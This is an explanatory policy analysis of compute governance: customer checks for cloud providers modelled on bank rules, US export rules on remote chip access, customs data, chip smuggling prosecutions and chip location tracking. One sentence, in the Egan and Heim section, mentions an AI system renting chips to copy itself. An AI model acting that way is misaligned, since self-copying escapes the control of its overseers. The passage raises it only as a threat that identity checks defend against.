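If Birch made its own technical decisions and trained the model as a paid service, the foreign company would not control Birch, and even a perfect ownership register would show nothing wrong. A compute rule aimed at such cases would have to require companies to report who pays for a run, who directs it and who will receive the model. Birch would be reporting on itself, although a provider could check a few of its answers. Payments leave bank records. A model with 400 billion parameters fills about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a provider that logs outgoing traffic could notice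 a transfer of that size. But Birch could send the model to its own office first, and the provider would not see where it went next.

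## Customer checks by banks and by cloud providers

Banks already do the kind of work needed to identify Ms Lin as the person behind Alder Models. Governments make banks find out who their customers are because money launderers need bank accounts. Several proposals would give compute providers a similar duty because AI developers need chips.

### A bank's duties in order

Suppose Alder Models opens an account at an American bank. The bank then has seven duties. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses these duties as a model for cloud companies.

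1. Identify the customer. The bank asks for Alder's name, address and registration number.
2. Verify the answers, for example against the British company register.
3. Find the owners. This means anyone with at least 25 percent of the shares, plus one person who runs the company.
4. Rate the risk. A company whose shares belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands should get a higher rating and more questions.
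5. Monitor the account for payments that don't fit what the customer said it would do.
6. Keep the records, usually for five years.
7. Report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, usually within 30 days, without telling the customer.

Alder supplies most of the information the bank uses to identify it and its owners. The bank may generally accept Alder's word that Mr Adams is the owner unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. But when the bank monitors the account, it has its own record of the payments. If Alder had described itself as a small consultancy and then received $6 million from Shanghai, that record would give the bank evidence that did not come from Alder.

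According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

A firm that expects an inspector will ask its customers the right questions that day, so the inspector learns little about what it normally does. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman avoided this problem in *Global Shell Games* (2012) by posing as customers. They wrote to company-formation agents, which set up companies for a fee. Under international standards, these agents should identify the real customer, normally by asking for certified copies of identity documents.

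The researchers sent more than 7,400 e-mails to about 3,700 agents in 182 countries. Each e-mail came from an invented consultant who wanted to set up a company and keep its ownership confidential. Of the agents who replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent who asked for no identity documents.

The researchers also calculated the average number of agents a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The last column gives this number as a rate.

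| Where the agents were | Approaches needed | Share of approaches that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | about 25 | 4% |
| Developing countries | about 12 | 8% |
| Rich countries | about 8 | 13% |

Agents in tax havens followed the rules best, and agents in the rich countries that had promoted the rules followed them worst. Only ten of 1,722 agents in the United States asked for certified documents. Cost doesn't explain this, since agents in poorer countries did better than those in rich ones. A more likely reason is that, after years of pressure from abroad, many tax havens license and inspect their agents, while most American states do neither.

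The researchers varied the e-mails at random to see what changed the agents' behaviour. Agents were no more likely to ask for identification when the e-mail mentioned the international rules, and they asked for it less often when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. A customer whose background suggested a link to terrorism received fewer replies.

The study covered only e-mails, and some agents who asked for nothing at first might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The study therefore probably overstates how easy it was to buy an anonymous company, but this should not affect the comparison between types of country very much.

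### Crying wolf

Banks can also report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models a bank that knows more about its customers than the government does. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a customer who turns out to be a money launderer. In the model, higher fines make the bank check its customers more carefully, up to a point. Beyond that, the bank protects itself by reporting customers it hardly suspects, and the government can no longer pick out the reports that matter.

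In an invented example, a bank's software flags 1,000 customers. Twenty look very suspicious, and each of them has a 50 percent chance of being a money launderer. Each of the other 980 has a 0.5 percent chance. Filing a report costs the bank $200, and the authorities have a 5 percent chance of discovering a launderer the bank did not report.

If the fine is $100,000, not reporting a very suspicious customer costs the bank $2,500 on average, and not reporting one of the others costs $25, so the bank reports only the 20 very suspicious customers. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting one of the others costs $250, so the bank reports all 1,000. Suppose the police can investigate 20 reports and the reports all look alike. They catch about ten launderers when the fine is $100,000 and probably none when it is $1 million.

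Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $500 fee would return the bank to filing only the 20 useful reports, even with the $1 million fine.

American banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in fiscal 2025. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. The institute has a reason to prefer a low figure because it wants lighter reporting rules, and banks aren't told when an officer finds a report in a database search and uses it without contacting them. The true share is therefore probably higher, but most reports still seem to go unused.

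The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN, which analyzes the reports they file, $229 million, less than 1 percent of that amount.

A bank can avoid both the report and the fine by refusing the customer. Our cook, who deposits cash after every wedding, is the kind of customer a bank may decide is not worth the trouble. In a 2018 study of banks near the Mexican border, GAO estimated that 80 percent limited or did not offer accounts to some high-risk customers because those customers attracted closer regulatory oversight. This practice, which bankers call de-risking, shuts out honest people because of their line of work. It also leaves the authorities with less information, since customers without accounts move their money in ways that are harder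 to see.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require compute providers to check their largest customers. They suggested setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so that the rules would apply to only a handful of developers. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and begin the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

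| Duty | What the provider would do |
|---|---|
| Identify | Collect the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and board members |
| Verify | Check the answers against government registers at home and abroad |
| Find the owners | Record the nationality, home address and official identity number of every beneficial owner and key manager |
| Rate the risk | Check sanctions lists, and look for ties to countries of concern, funding from an unclear source and unusually large orders |
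| Monitor | Watch for compute use that grows beyond the stated project, or that looks like training when the customer said it would only run models |
| Keep records | Record whom it served and whom it refused |
| Report | Tell the government about customers that match a high-risk profile |

Two of these checks would help with the companies in the last section. Asking about the source of funding could expose the foreign lender behind Birch Labs. Providers would also have to ask whether a customer planned to rent the compute to someone else. Egan and Heim mention that identity checks would also help against an AI system that tried to rent chips to copy itself, because it would have to show that it was a legitimate legal entity.

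Egan and Heim admit that a provider would struggle to verify what a customer uses the compute for. Some cloud companies sell services that technically prevent them from seeing a customer's data. As a starting point, Egan and Heim suggest using information from the order, such as how many chips the customer wants and how the provider should connect them.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a version of these checks for American cloud companies. The companies would have had to have a written programme for identifying customers and certify it every year. They would also have had to determine whether each customer and its beneficial owners were American and, for foreign customers, collect and verify details such as the address, the source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

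The proposal also covered foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy cloud services from an American provider and resell them. Without this rule, Alder could have rented through a reseller in Dubai, and the provider's records would have shown only the reseller. The provider would have had to make sure its resellers ran their own checks, and drop those that did not. American banks have a similar duty when they hold accounts for foreign banks, whose customers they never meet.

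A provider would also have had to report a foreign customer's training run to the department within 15 days if the model might help with cyberattacks. Heim and Egan (2023) explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that Executive Order 14110's initial definition of such models covered every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They supported that threshold but wanted the department's rule to explicitly cover models without special cyber abilities, in case a later definition excluded them.

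The department had not finalised the proposal when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks are based on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still introduce them. For now, American cloud companies check their customers mainly to prevent fraud and to comply with sanctions and export controls.

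### The rule of November 2026

Export controls did not originally cover rented compute. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally rent one in Malaysia.

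The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap by regulating the export of chips to data centres, without declaring that renting them out is itself an export. Suppose Cedar Cloud orders 2,000 H100s from an American server maker for a data centre it is building in Finland. The server maker needs a licence if it knows that Cedar will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

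Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The server maker therefore can't protect itself by never asking who Cedar's customers are. But if Cedar lies convincingly, the server maker has probably not broken this rule.

Cedar has duties of its own after delivery. It needs a licence if it had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but signs one above the threshold a year later. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale. US rules usually ignore a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value comes from controlled American components, but BIS does not extend this exemption to chips under the new control, which stay controlled inside a foreign server.

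Under the rule, data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must also investigate their customers thoroughly and establish whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This goes further than the licence test, which depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. On a literal reading, Alder would still pass that test even if Cedar's staff discovered Ms Lin. But a hidden Chinese owner would give Cedar good reason to ask whether the managers in Singapore really run the company. BIS could settle the matter by making beneficial ownership part of the licence test.

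"Commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, don't need a licence. BIS says they don't pose the same national security threat. The exemption makes sense for an online shop, but it depends on the purpose of the work, which providers find hardest to check. A company that runs a video app may also develop language models, and could describe that work as work on its recommender system. Cedar could compare the job the customer describes with the size and wiring of the cluster it ordered, or use the kind of chip telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari tested.

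Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to companies that want to buy more American chips, and less to operators that plan to run their existing chips until they wear out.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. This condition makes the seller a reporting entity for the exempt shipments, like the cook's employer.

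Finally, the rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to set up a worldwide system of chip licences that treated groups of countries differently. The Diffusion Rule also included controls on the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS has kept the worldwide reach of a separate rule that extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without that reach, Cedar could avoid the new licence by buying from a Taiwanese factory.

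### Objections and replies

Critics object to how the government made the rule. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to issue it without first asking for public comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, when the rule will have been in force for two months. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries and leaves open how the government will measure success. An agency can reasonably argue that a long consultation would have given everyone time to buy chips before the deadline, but that does not explain the missing evidence.

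The economic objection is that American firms lose business and China learns to manage without them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them in overseas data centres. Its analysts Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) supported some restrictions in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written a week before the rule, but warned that badly designed ones damage US interests.

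BIS defends the rule as a way to close the rental gap in its existing controls. The rule also applies to foreign companies, which partly addresses the economic objection. If it covered only American cloud companies, their customers could move to a foreign rival with the same Nvidia chips. Because the rule applies to the chips wherever they are, the foreign rival needs a licence too. The rule doesn't cover a cloud company that uses only Chinese chips, but for now such a company probably can't offer the same performance.

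Supporters of customer checks disagree about whether to cut off whole countries. Heim and Egan argued against it in 2023. They wrote that an exported chip is very hard to control, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and switch it off at any time. They would have blocked only organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that US companies may not supply without a licence. Other Chinese customers would have kept renting, and the government would have seen how much they used. Heim and Egan also wanted providers to report every six months how much compute each region was buying, to reveal customers who split their work to stay below the threshold.

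The November rule reduces this visibility, since a Chinese developer that can't get a licence has a reason to hide its identity or go elsewhere. But Heim and Egan based their advice partly on the models of the time, which had not yet shown serious risks to national security, and they expected the government to tighten access once models did. BIS now says that rented compute could help train models for cyber-espionage and weapons development. By Heim and Egan's reasoning, the case for tighter limits is stronger than it was in 2023, though it's less clear that a headquarters test is the best way to set them.

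### Which banking lessons carry over

Compute providers have three advantages over banks. They measure what they sell precisely, very few of them can host the largest training runs, and each large customer brings in enough money to pay for a proper investigation. A $100,000 investigation of Alder would add about 0.2 percent to the bill on a $43 million contract for 10,000 H100s, while no bank could spend that much investigating the cook.

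Having few providers helps less than it seems, however, unless nearly all of them are strict. If an anonymous customer approached ten providers, and each accepted such customers as often as company-formation agents in rich countries do, 13 percent of the time, the chance that at least one would accept is about 75 percent. At the 4 percent rate for tax havens, it is still 34 percent. It falls below 10 percent only if each provider accepts such customers about 1 percent of the time or less.

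Large contracts can pay for good customer checks, but they also tempt providers to skip them. A bank loses little by closing a small business account, while a young cloud company with large debts might not survive losing one $43 million customer. The agents in *Global Shell Games* asked fewer questions when customers offered more money, and reminders about the rules did not help. A customer with something to hide could look for the provider that most needs the business and pay above the market price. Penalties for skipping checks should therefore grow with the value of the contract, and the staff who approve customers should not work for the sales department.

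Sellers further up the chain have the same conflict of interest. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nobody has proved the suspicions, and renting chips to Chinese companies may have been legal at the time. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. Still, a provider can itself need checking, and that check then depends on a supplier with billions of dollars at stake.

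Over-reporting should be easier to avoid with compute than with payments. A bank has to decide whether a payment looks suspicious, and it protects itself from fines by reporting whenever it's unsure. A regulator could instead tell cloud providers to report every customer above a fixed number of chip-hours, and fine them only for careless errors in the chip-hours, the customer's identity or its owners. Providers would have little to guess, and a government office could read every report, since there would be hundreds a year instead of millions. A separate channel for suspicions would still be useful, with small penalties for failing to report so that providers don't file reports just to protect themselves.

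The November rule relies more on judgment, because a seller has to decide what it "knows" about someone else's customers. Of the problems seen in banking, blanket refusals are therefore the most worrying here, and they may have already started. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Nvidia has told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that suppliers and investors are pulling back from anything related to China. Some of this is a pause while companies apply for licences. But if it lasts, a Malaysian university or hospital that wants a few hundred chips could be in the cook's position, and some buyers would turn to sellers who ask no questions.

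Banks also learned that a customer refused by one bank may try another, and US law now lets them share some information about suspected money launderers. Cloud companies worry that sharing customer data with competitors would break antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Each provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold was also renting heavily elsewhere. But the method matches identities, so a customer could evade it by using a different nominee at each provider.

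## Customs declarations and the tracking of AI chips

Customer checks cover only the chips whose owners do the checks. If a smuggler has moved chips to an unknown data centre, nobody checks who uses them, so governments also need to know where the chips are. Most advanced chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data centre, and a customs declaration is usually the first official record of where they went.

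### What an importer declares

Suppose Cedar Cloud brings 250 servers into Finland for its new data centre. Each server holds eight H100s and costs $300,000. Four entries on the declaration matter most:

| Entry | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product code | A six-digit number from a system that nearly all countries share, often with extra national digits | The code for servers |
| Value | The price of the goods, from which officials work out the tax | $75 million |
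| Origin | The country that made the goods, which may not be the one that shipped them | United States |
| Consignee | The party that receives the goods | Cedar Cloud |

The product code is a poor way to identify AI chips. A graphics card shipped outside a server generally falls under the code for computer parts, along with memory modules and empty cases. Exporters of controlled American goods also file a separate export-control classification, but they choose it themselves.

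Customs software gives each shipment a risk score, based on things like the importer's history, the route and whether the price is normal for the product. Officers release most low-scoring shipments without looking at them, and check the papers or open the boxes for the others. After the goods have cleared customs and left the port, sometimes years later, auditors can visit the importer and trace the shipment through the company's books. If Cedar had declared the servers at $100,000 each, its bank statements would show that it had paid three times as much. The usual purpose of these audits is to find unpaid tax.

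### Two records of the same trade

Officials can also check imports against mirror data, the exporting country's records of the same trade. Suppose that in one year the United States records exports of 500 of these servers, worth $150 million, to Finland, while Finland records imports of only $98.4 million.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| US record of exports to Finland (500 servers) | $150.0 million |
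| 80 servers still in transit on 31 December | −$24.0 million |
| 60 servers that entered the EU through the Netherlands, which counted them as its own imports | −$18.0 million |
| Freight and insurance on the other 360, which importers include in the value and exporters leave out (2.5%) | +$2.7 million |
| What Finland should have recorded | $110.7 million |
| What Finland recorded | $98.4 million |
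| Unexplained | $12.3 million |

About three-quarters of the original gap has an innocent explanation. The remaining $12.3 million could mean that 40 servers disappeared, or that all 360 arrived and importers understated their value by 11 percent. Officials could tell which happened by comparing the number of servers as well as their value. In practice, analysts seldom know the adjustments this precisely, so a single gap is weak evidence.

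In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's record of its exports to China with China's record of imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gaps between the two records were larger for heavily taxed goods. Shipping costs and delays can't easily explain this pattern, because they affect most products whatever their tax rate. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax was associated with about 3 percent more evasion, measured by the ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's. That ratio would be about 35 percent higher for a product taxed at a rate ten points above another's.

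The gap was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring some goods as those similar products, in addition to understating values. Because the study compares products, something else about highly taxed goods could explain part of the pattern, but it is hard to think of an innocent cause that would also depend on the tax rates of similar goods.

Comparing export and import records could also help detect chip smuggling. Export controls create a motive to smuggle chips above a performance limit but not chips just below it. If the records disagreed much more for the faster chips, ordinary trade friction would be unlikely to explain the difference. However, the method finds only smuggling that makes the two records disagree. It would miss a chip that enters Malaysia with matching papers before someone sends it on to another country.

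### How importers and officials adapted

By 1990 the Philippine government was paying a private company to inspect imports before they left the exporting country. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers had a reason to split or undervalue their orders. The government then cut the limit to $500, but only for goods from some countries, which allowed the economist Dean Yang to compare those goods with the rest in *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008).

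The small-shipment trick became less common, as the government had hoped. But more goods from the affected countries arrived through export-processing zones, which were exempt from import duty. The increase equaled 2.7 percent of all imports from those countries, and Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. This is displacement, in which activity moves to places or forms the system does not cover. It was greatest for products with high tariffs and large volumes, probably because finding a new route has a fixed cost that only large evaders can justify.

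Pre-shipment inspection could still be worthwhile. In a separate study of many countries, *Integrity for Hire* (2008), Yang found that import duty revenue grew considerably faster after governments hired such inspectors. But the Philippine result is a warning for chip controls, since AI servers are valuable and buyers want thousands of them. The extra licences that the United States now requires for five countries may divert some shipments through other countries.

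At Madagascar's main port, a computer was supposed to assign customs declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it did, and found that some inspectors were matched with particular brokers, who file the declarations, far more often than chance predicts. The declarations handled by these pairs had a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors found fraud in them less often and cleared them faster.

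The authorities then gave the job of assigning inspectors to an outside party. This disrupted the old scheme, which supports the researchers' reading of the data, but a new form of manipulation soon appeared. The researchers estimate that the lost revenue came to about 3 percent of all taxes collected, and that a few inspectors and brokers were responsible for most of it. Risk scores and thorough inspections are of little use if the importer can choose the inspector. An agency that inspects data centres could run the same statistical test on its own staff, though it would need many more visits than a new agency is likely to make.

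### What the papers recorded in chip smuggling cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought several cases over AI chips since early 2025.

| Case | What the records showed | Where prosecutors say the goods went |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Buyers named an end user to the server suppliers, allegedly falsely | Malaysia, with the final destination under investigation |
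| California, August 2025 | The consignees were in Singapore and Malaysia, but payments came from Hong Kong and China | China |
| Florida, November 2025 | The exporter had the name of an estate agency, and the goods went to Malaysia and Thailand | China |
| Texas, December 2025 | Shipping papers misdescribed the goods | China and Hong Kong |
| New York, March and December 2026 | Orders came from companies that allegedly hid the real buyers | China |

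Most of these cases are still allegations, but in the Texas case a businessman pleaded guilty and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In the California case, the export papers looked ordinary until investigators compared them with bank records. Customs officers don't normally see who paid for a shipment.

The New York case is the largest. In March 2026 prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. In December they added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). All three defendants are now charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring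 to send Nvidia servers* (2026). One is awaiting trial and two are at large.

Prosecutors say that Shao's companies placed orders as a front for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singaporean data centre company already under suspicion. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) values the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would buy about 67,000 chips.

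The defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), they used "dummy" servers, replicas that stood in for real machines already on their way to China. US inspectors apparently saw what the records had led them to expect, so if the allegation is true, the inspection gave the authorities false confidence.

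There is no reliable count of smuggled AI chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from court cases, news reports and sellers' advertisements, which cover an unknown share of the trade. If the New York allegations are accurate, one network may have moved a number of chips equal to almost half the central estimate, though probably over more than a year. In 90 days at 35 percent of peak speed, 140,000 H100s could do about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 38 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

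Nvidia's public position has changed. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, recalls that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitor themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators he believed smuggling was happening. Tom's Hardware reported that, after the March indictment, senators had called earlier assurances by Nvidia executives "materially false or misleading". Huang may have believed what he said in 2025, but he was relying on buyers' self-reports.

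### After the border

Cedar's declaration can be correct when filed and out of date a week later. It records that 250 servers entered Finland on a certain day for a certain company. If Cedar resells 50 of them, or a thief takes them, the declaration doesn't change. Anyone moving them out of the EU should file an export declaration, but a smuggler won't file one or will describe the goods as something else.

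Resale can leave a seller's records wrong about where a chip is, even if no one lied at the first sale. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices, inside a Russian cruise missile. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that Nvidia, when asked about these modules in Russian drones, said that it did not sell them in Russia but that they were available in resale markets.

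Megaspeed is a similar case on a larger scale. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). Both can be true, because Megaspeed could have bought from a reseller. An authority that regularly matched Nvidia's list of suspended customers with import records would have had a reason to ask who supplied the chips.

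The US government has added checks for the chips it allows into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test chips such as Nvidia's H200 before export and confirm that their performance matches the licence application. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and can't have a financial interest in any party to the sale. This verifies the product description much better than a customs code does, but it doesn't show where the chips are a month later. For that, the rule relies on the buyer. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list remote users connected with China, Russia and several other countries.

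A customs declaration also does not cover how the hardware is used. A server can stay in Finland permanently while a customer in another country rents it, and identifying that customer requires customer checks.

### A register of chips

Customs offices record shipments, but they could not produce a list of the chips now in Finland. A chip register would provide that list. Fist and Grunewald proposed one, along with random inspections, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). The register would record each chip's serial number, current owner and location, and the owner would report when the chip was sold, moved or destroyed.

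In Cedar's case, the server maker would enter 2,000 serial numbers in the register when it sold the machines. An inspector could then look up exactly which chips to expect in Finland. An authority could also use the register to check whether compute reports were complete, as researchers used the land registry to check the British register of overseas owners.

A register of AI chips works best if the last registered owner stays responsible for each chip. A company that sells 50 servers will then want the buyer to confirm the transfer, because otherwise the seller remains responsible for the chips in them. This incentive fails if the same smuggler owns both companies, or if the last registered owner is a shell company that disappears. The register would also be incomplete at the start, because nobody has a full record of the chips already sold and resold.

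The most advanced chips are easier to register than most goods because they are few, expensive and numbered at the factory. But a serial number on a label can be copied onto a dummy chip, and a database entry is unverified until somebody compares it with the chip itself.

### Visiting the site

An inspector can make that comparison by visiting the data centre. Timing matters a great deal. If Cedar knows the date, it can borrow servers for the day or move unregistered ones away. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, therefore argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. (How many machines an inspector should open depends on how few missing chips would matter, which is a larger question for international agreements.)

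Dummy servers would fool an inspector who only counts boxes, even on an unannounced visit. The inspector could detect them by having each server run a short calculation or having the chip prove its identity electronically. These tests would take longer than reading labels, but with a register the inspector would know the serial numbers and could choose which to test on the spot.

Visits have the same weakness as the Madagascan inspections. If the owner can influence who comes, or learns the schedule from a friend in the agency, random selection doesn't work.

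### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could also report its own location. In one approach, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number over the internet, and the chip sends back a reply that only its built-in secret key could have produced. The trusted computer measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away.

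If the trusted computer is in Singapore, a chip in neighbouring Malaysia can pass this test easily. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can't make the reply travel faster than light, so a chip in China can't appear to be close to Singapore. However, a chip that is where its owner says it is may look too far away if its connection is slow, and somebody would have to check it.

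The method has limits. A chip in a data centre with no internet connection can't reply, an owner may be able to disable the software, and someone who extracted the secret key could send replies from another machine. The chip also has to reply repeatedly, since one reply proves its location only at that moment. The replies don't reveal who is using the chip.

Nvidia has built software that uses the delay in communication between servers to get a sense of a chip's location (Szkutak, 2025, *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*). According to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, the feature would be an optional update for customers. An optional update is useful to an honest data centre that worries about theft, but a smuggler will not install it.

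### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to becoming law. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. That version would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether they have been illegally diverted.

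The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, location signals and company attestations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents this choice as flexibility, because on-site audits would suit offline data centres. An attestation is a self-report, so if the department settled for attestations, the law would add little to what buyers already promise. The inspection option refers to "periodic" audits, and the bill does not require them to be random.

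Rehman compares the deadlines with those in the 2025 version:

| Requirement | 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year |
| Firms must report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be | 180 days | One year |
| The department finishes its assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |

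After the assessment, the department would have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, but it could decide not to. Keeping a record of every exported chip's location and end user would also be optional. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. That seems right, because a location signal can't be checked without a record of where the chip should be.

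The duty to report failures may be the most useful part of the bill, because a chip that stopped responding would alert the department to a possible diversion. It could also produce many false alarms. If American companies had two million chips abroad and 1 percent of them failed to respond in a given month, the department would receive reports on 20,000 chips, most of them broken or switched off. Faults should be scattered across many owners, but a diverted shipment would make hundreds of one buyer's chips stop responding at about the same time, so the department could look for clusters first.

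The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsors the bill and used to design chips as a physicist. He told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives who discussed the technical questions with him had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

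Foster's account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the bill passing, but it fits other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes run on H100s. Nvidia's own optional software also suggests that such checks are feasible. Trade associations correctly reply that nobody has validated the technology at global scale. The Action Fund objects that validation at that scale requires deployment. The department could address both points by deploying the technology first at the largest foreign data centres.

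Locating the chips of a cooperative data centre looks achievable now. Building a mechanism that a well-funded smuggler cannot disable is much harder, and most of the evidence that location checks are feasible concerns the easier task. The easier task would still help, because if honest data centres routinely respond to location checks, inspectors can spend their time on the ones that don't.

Another objection is that location-reporting features on chips might give attackers or a foreign government access to them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft bill excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that weaken cybersecurity, and postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to worry. Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 to ask whether its H20 chips contained back doors,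 and buyers in other countries could ask the same question.

The bill is not yet law, but its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final package.

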